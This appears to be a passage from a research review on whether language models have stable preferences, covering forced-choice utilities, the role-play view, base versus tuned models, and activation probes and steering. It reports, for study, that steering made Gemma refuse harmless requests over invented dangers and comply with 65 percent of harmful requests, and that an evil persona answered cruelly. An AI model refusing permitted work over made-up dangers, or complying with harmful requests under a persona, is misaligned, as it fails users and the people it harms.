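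The models' descriptions of themselves were less stable than their visits. The researchers adapted a questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, with 42 statements and a total score between 42 and 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but it averaged 204 when the prompt also asked it to put its reply in a code block. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 after it rated an unrelated dialogue for publication. The scores therefore don't measure a steady opinion of the model's own condition.

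### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models will work for the outcomes that their forced choices suggest they prefer, as people usually work for what they want. They had seven post-trained models choose between outcomes of four kinds. Three kinds involved saving the lives of people from different countries, people of different religions, and animals of different species, and the fourth involved government policies. Utilities fitted using Mazeika and colleagues' method predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, so the rankings were about as orderly as such rankings get.

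The same models then entered a writing competition, in which they wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promise.

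More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and a larger difference in utility didn't produce one. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

The same judges could detect better and worse work when the prompt changed in other ways:

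| Change to the prompt | How often that version won (%) |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2 |
| An added appeal to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2 |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5 |

The appeal for effort rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best. But in three of the four kinds of outcome, even the lowest-ranked outcomes saved someone or something from death, so a writer who cared about the result would have had a reason to work hard in both versions of the incentive test. Zhou and Ackerman partly address this by comparing preferred outcomes with a competition that had no stated prize, and they again found no reliable benefit. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, just as a person might not.

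Training on text prediction may explain these results. A description of a world-class essayist in the prompt, or a demand for an exceptional essay, makes good writing a more likely continuation. The name of the charity that will receive the prize is almost no evidence of how good the essay is. If the quality of a model's writing depends mainly on what the prompt implies about quality, preferring one outcome wouldn't improve the writing. This would explain how a model can have a precise ranking of outcomes that doesn't affect its effort at all, but the study had no base models with which to test it.

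Zhou and Ackerman conclude that troubling preferences found by forced choice, such as valuing some nationalities above others, aren't necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the concern is how much effort a model puts into its work, but too broad if it also covers the decisions a model makes. A model that has to divide a relief budget between countries could apply the ranking directly, which requires no motivation to write well.

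### Which dispositions carry over

Reluctance to do harm carries over best to tasks. Models rate harmful tasks below doing nothing, avoid harmful questions when they have to answer the one they pick, and write worse when their writing would benefit a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman also describe *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Developers train for refusals directly, so this agreement between what models say and what they do is good evidence about the assistant but very little about the base model.

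Interest in a topic also carries over to the tasks a model must then perform, at least in the newer Claude models and when nothing competes with it. Models favor certain kinds of work even when they have to do what they choose, though it is still unclear how much of this comes from disliking tedium and how much from avoiding errors. They don't work harder for the world events they rank higher, and their general principles predict their particular decisions poorly.

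A model's description of its own priorities is not a reliable guide to how it makes decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* used models' decisions about medical diagnosis to infer which errors each one treated as most important to avoid. Many models were fairly consistent in this, but they had significant trouble reporting those priorities accurately and adopting different ones when a user specified them. A hospital that wanted to know how a model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm would have to infer it from the model's decisions.

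## Whether the preferences belong to the predictor or to the character it plays

A language model produces the words of many characters, much as a novelist can write convincing lines for a miser without being one. Its choices may therefore express the preferences of whichever character it is playing, usually a helpful assistant, and the network that predicts the words may have none.

### The role-play view

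*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this idea for base models. A developer can make a simple chatbot by putting a script before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The base model then continues the text with what such an assistant would be likely to write next. The character can change during the conversation. If the conversation starts to read like the story of a rejected lover, or of a computer that attacks people to protect itself, the most likely next words change to fit that story, because the training text contains many like it.

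Some researchers call the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, terms from a 2022 online essay. The essay compares a model to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which don't. On this view, a character can at least appear to have preferences, but the simulator has none.

A human actor usually knows the part in advance, whereas a base model doesn't have to settle on one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers a series of yes-or-no questions and then reveals that the object was, say, a pencil. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a spoon instead, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. Each answer narrowed the range of objects that would fit, but the chatbot never chose one. A reasoning model could avoid this by first writing the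 object down in hidden notes.

A base model's preferences could depend on the character it is playing. If it picks a kayak over a painting, the speaker is more likely to be someone who likes the outdoors, and the model's next few choices may fit that character. In a new session it might pick the painting and continue as an art lover. Its preferences would look consistent within each conversation but not across the two.

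Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and say it is unclear how post-training affects it. They suggest that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down in post-trained models. This is a large gap, because nearly all the experiments on preferences used such models.

### Why a perfect predictor could choose badly

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that next-word prediction is the wrong kind of process for making choices, however well a model does it. A rational chooser picks the action with the highest expected value, while a predictor picks the description of an action most likely to come next in the text, and probability follows different rules from value.

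Suppose a model has to complete "For the living room, I'd buy a". It gives "armchair" a probability of 0.4, "sofa" 0.3 and "couch" 0.3. If it always outputs the most likely word, it outputs "armchair". But "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing, and their combined probability is 0.6. If English had only one word for both, the model would have output that word instead.

Suppose the sofa is worth 10 to the buyer and the armchair 8. Calling the sofa a couch doesn't change its value, so "a sofa or a couch" is also worth 10, the average of 10 and 10. Goldstein points out that the value of "one or the other" is the average of the two values, while its probability is the sum of the two probabilities. Splitting an option into two descriptions therefore lowers the probability of each without lowering its value.

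Researchers can mostly avoid this particular problem by giving each option a single letter or by adding up the probabilities of synonyms. Neither remedy helps with Goldstein's main example. Here a model is unsure which ranking of three actions the text will express, and it gives four rankings these probabilities:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
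| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

By these figures, "A" beats "B", "B" beats "C" and "C" beats "A", each with a probability of 0.6. A model that always gives the most likely answer therefore has cyclic preferences, and a trader could take its money by repeatedly charging it to trade around the cycle.

This is the voting cycle that Chawla and colleagues used to explain contradictory choices. Goldstein adds that the model's choices could form a cycle even if its probabilities exactly matched what the writers of such texts would choose.

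Bets show the same problem. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, and suppose a model considers three estimates of their chances:

| Probability of the estimate | Chance of A (%) | Chance of B (%) | Chance of A or B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

When asked about each event separately, the model gives the most likely figure, which is 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B. For "A or B" it gives 30 percent, because the last two estimates agree on that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. If the model trades at these odds, it will pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A happens, pay $40 for the same bet on B, and sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30. It then loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could instead average the estimates, which gives 21 percent for A, 25 percent for B and 46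 percent for "A or B". Because the first two add up to the third, nobody could exploit them.

### Predicting someone who is coherent

A good predictor of a coherent agent's words would choose coherently to the extent that it knows which agent it is predicting. If one ranking of the options has a probability above 0.5, the likeliest answer to each pairwise choice matches that ranking. Even when no ranking reaches 0.5, many mixtures of rankings produce no cycle. The argument therefore shows only that intransitive preferences can arise when the probability is spread over enough rankings in certain ways, although Goldstein writes that they are guaranteed.

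A model that samples its answers, instead of always giving the most likely one, can contradict itself whenever it gives some probability to more than one ranking, but how often it does so depends on how strongly it favors one of them. If it gives one ranking of three options a probability of 0.9 and the reverse ranking 0.1, and answers each pair once in a separate session, it will produce a cycle 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random answers.

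Goldstein accepts part of the reply. Within one conversation, the model can make later answers fit its earlier ones because they are in the text. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the context, which may be coherent, from the agent of the model, which isn't. This is close to the role-play view, since each conversation can have a sensible character of its own even though the network can be exploited when it is consulted afresh each time.

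Goldstein also argues that training keeps predictors from becoming certain, because texts vary and developers penalise extreme predictions. But training also rewards near certainty when the text leaves little doubt about the next word, as in "The capital of France is". Post-training can make an assistant's choices similarly predictable by rewarding the same kind of answer every time. Goldstein sets post-training aside because a tuned model still outputs probabilities over words. That is true, but the argument depends on those probabilities being spread over conflicting rankings, and post-training may well remove much of that spread.

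### A base model and its tuned version

The ladder test described earlier, in which seven improving versions of an outcome each compete with the same fixed alternative, included both a base and a tuned version of GLM-4.5. For the base version, only 10.1 percent of the curves never fell as the outcome improved, the lowest score of any model. The tuned hybrid version scored 70.7 percent with reasoning and 79.5 percent without. Ajayi and colleagues call this strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many characters, from which post-training selects.

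But a mixture of sensible characters should pass the test. Anyone who would choose mild happiness for a stranger over saving an alligator would also choose strong happiness for the stranger. So as the happiness increases, the share of characters who choose it can only rise or stay level, even if they disagree about how much the alligator's life matters. The share could dip only if the wording of a step also changed which characters were likely to be speaking. That is possible, since "a faint flicker of contentment" sounds like a novel and "a human is happy for ten minutes" like a questionnaire, but the experiment didn't test it.

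Ajayi and colleagues also measured the two versions' answers differently. The hybrid wrote out its answers at a temperature of zero, which tends to produce rates near 0 or 100 percent, and a curve that stays level passes. For the base model, they read the probabilities of the possible answers. If they did not round those probabilities, a curve would fail over a drop from 50.2 to 50.1 percent. Seven unrelated numbers would come out in rising order only once in 5,040 tries, so even 10.1 percent would then be far above chance.

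Other measures suggest that the base model followed the steps well. A statistical test found a reliable upward trend in 87.4 percent of its curves, the second-highest share among the 16 set-ups. Knowing the step helped to predict held-out choices on 99 of the 100 ladders, the best result of any set-up. The 87.4 percent is hard to reconcile with Ajayi and colleagues' statement in an appendix that the base model's trend ran in the wrong direction, because the test looks only for upward trends.

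The researchers lacked the hardware to check whether the base model could put the steps of a single ladder in order, which the hybrid did correctly at least 97.5 percent of the time. That check would have helped show whether the base model understood the question, since base models often handle multiple-choice formats badly. Its low score is weak evidence that it has no ordered preferences, because the score may mean only that its probabilities fluctuate slightly from step to step. Scoring the hybrid's probabilities the same way would make the comparison much fairer.

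### A direction that predicts choices

Another approach is to look inside a model for something that works like a preference and see what happens to it when the character changes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. The models chose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included ordinary requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers used Mazeika and colleagues' method to calculate a utility for each task from these choices.

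They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads, at the end of a prompt containing a single task. A linear probe turns these numbers into a predicted utility:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of their weights and $b$ is a constant. The researchers fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to adjust the method and tested the result on the remaining 1,000. The predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

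A probe could do well by recognising kinds of task, such as mathematics, that the model tends to choose. To check this, the researchers kept the task the same and changed what the prompt said about the model's tastes. After "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved closely with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. Out of 50 tasks, the score for the one matching that interest changed the most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

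### Changing the choice from inside

The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers used it to steer Gemma. They added this direction to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. With a change of only 6 percent of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the task that received the addition about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1 percent, and a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

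The direction can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma doesn't depend on it. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, only 1 to 2 percent of the choices changed, so the network must carry much the same information elsewhere. Steering also largely failed on Qwen. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, reversing the push never shifted Qwen's choices by more than 17 percentage points, even with pushes far stronger than those used on Gemma. The probe had predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, so a direction that predicts choices well doesn't necessarily control them.

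Steering affected more than the choice between tasks. Steering in the positive direction raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65 percent. Steering in the opposite direction made it refuse some harmless requests because of dangers it had invented.

### The evil persona

Gilg and colleagues then gave the models other characters to play, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a reply that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. On average, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the default assistant, and 1.15 points higher when it played Damien Kross.

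To test whether the words of the conversation alone could explain the flip in Gemma, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate network that only represents the meaning of text. This probe scored harmful tasks lower under both characters, so the flip seems to reflect how the character values the task as well as what the text contains. The original probe also separated true statements from false ones, and the order reversed when the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar.

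On harmful tasks, the gap clearly reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both points, the gap shrank toward zero without reversing.

The assistant's probe also predicted the evil character's task choices, though poorly, with its predictions correlating with that character's utilities at 0.24. The two characters' utilities correlated at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than guessing. Steering worked on all six added characters and could make Damien Kross choose a harmless task, which is evidence against the idea that the direction merely makes the model obey its character description.

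In open conversation, steering strengthened whichever character the model was playing. When the unsteered model was asked to say, as Damien Kross, what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play him and recommended empathy. When steered in the positive direction, it answered as Kross and praised betrayal and screams. The direction seems to represent something like "good by the standards of whoever is speaking". It doesn't represent a fixed set of values, because the same steering never made the default assistant noticeably evil.

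It is less clear whether a probe from the ordinary assistant also works when training, rather than a prompt, creates the character. On eleven characters trained into Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe predicted the characters' choices better than the assistant's own utilities did. But when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe failed, with a correlation of −0.10. The study also did not test a base model, so we don't know whether a preference direction like the probe's exists before post-training.

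### Whose preferences they are

The preferences could belong to the predictor, to the trained assistant or to no one. These answers make different predictions:

| Owner | If the prompt changes the character | If only the wording or labels change | In the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor | The ranking stays the same | The ranking stays the same | Much the same ranking |
| The trained assistant | The ranking changes with the character | The ranking stays the same | A weaker or different ranking |
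| No one | The ranking may change | The ranking changes too | No lasting ranking |

The evidence least supports the view that the preferences belong to the predictor. A one-paragraph description of a character partly reversed Gemma's ranking of tasks. Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent behind all the characters. If such an agent existed, a probe trained on one character and tested on another should make errors biased toward the agent's preferences. The default assistant is the natural candidate for this agent. But the errors were biased mainly toward the character used for training. After the researchers accounted for that, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

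Some habits may still belong to the predictor. Always answering "A" doesn't suit an assistant, a mathematician or a sadist, and is easier to explain as a property of the network than as a character's preference. Nobody has tested whether such habits stay the same when the character changes.

The trained assistant character is the best candidate for the holder of preferences between tasks. Telling Gemma "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed its utilities, which correlated at 0.975 with its utilities without any instruction. This fits the idea that post-training makes one character the default, and also the finding that the chat version of Llama leaned toward answering "no" to moral questions while its base version did not. The prediction about base models remains almost untested because the GLM comparison is too uneven to settle it.

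When a choice is close, the best answer is that the preference belongs to neither the predictor nor the character. If a new label reverses a model's choice between two victims, there is no stable preference to attribute to either the predictor or the character. But this doesn't explain how a probe could predict Gemma's choices on topics that weren't in the probe's training data.

Shanahan and colleagues would probably accept that the assistant chooses consistently but still deny that anyone has the preference, since in their view the assistant is only a part the model plays. Experiments on choices can't settle whether they are right, because an agent with a preference and a model that reliably plays such an agent would make the same choices. If a preference is just a tendency to make the same choice when irrelevant details change, as this report uses the word, a character can have one.

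The distinction also matters less once a model can act. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while only playing a part. A company that gives its model a new character may in effect hand the account to a chooser with different preferences, which tests of the default assistant may not reveal.
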